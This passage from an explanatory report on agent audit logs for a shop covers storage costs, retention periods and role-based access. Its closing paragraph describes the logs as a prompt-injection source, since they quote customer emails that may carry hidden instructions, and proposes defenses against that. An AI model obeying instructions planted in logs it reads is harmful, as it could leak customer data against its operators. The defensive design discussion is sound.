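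| What the shop keeps | Per task | Per day | After 183 days | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit records only | 8 × 512 bytes = 4.1 kB | 0.041 GB | 7.5 GB | $0.15 |
| Each conversation once | 11,000 tokens × 4 bytes = 44 kB | 0.44 GB | 80.5 GB | $1.61 |
| Every prompt exactly as sent | 40,000 tokens × 4 bytes = 160 kB | 1.6 GB | 293 GB | $5.86 |
| 20 screenshots of 500 kB each | 10 MB | 100 GB | 18,300 GB | $366 |

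Even five years of complete prompts would take up about 2.9 terabytes and cost about $58 a month to store. Only screenshots make storage a noticeable expense. Searching takes more planning than storing, because these agents would write 80,000 audit records a day. Searches were slow at 50,000 records in Jing's test, and the agents would pass that number within 15 hours. An indexed database would avoid the delay.

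Since the bill hardly changes, the shop can set each period by how long the data stay useful and how much harm they could do. It might keep audit records for several years and encrypted conversations for six months, and suspend deletion of any record involved in a dispute. A shop that learns of most problems within weeks could reasonably keep conversations for less time, unless the law sets a minimum.

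### Who may read it

Metadata is enough to answer most questions about a refund. Priya can check whether a payment went through, and an auditor can add up the day's refunds, without opening any emails. The shop can therefore give them access only to the metadata. An investigator may need the content too, and the shop could require them to name the record, give a reason and get a second person's approval before opening it. The gateway would log that access in the same chain. Tom should be able to see the records about his own refund, but not Priya's other work.

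Access rules are harder to write when the reader is an AI agent. The agent can combine records that an employee may open one at a time, producing, for example, a list of customers who mentioned an illness. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of such combined data and whether the user may see the combined answer.

A shop with 10,000 tasks a day would probably use a model to read its records, as METR does. The log then becomes another source of prompt injection, because it contains Tom's email word for word, along with any instructions that someone hid in other emails. A model that reads the log should have no tools for sending data elsewhere and no access to the keys. A separate program can decrypt just the records the investigation covers and pass them to the model.
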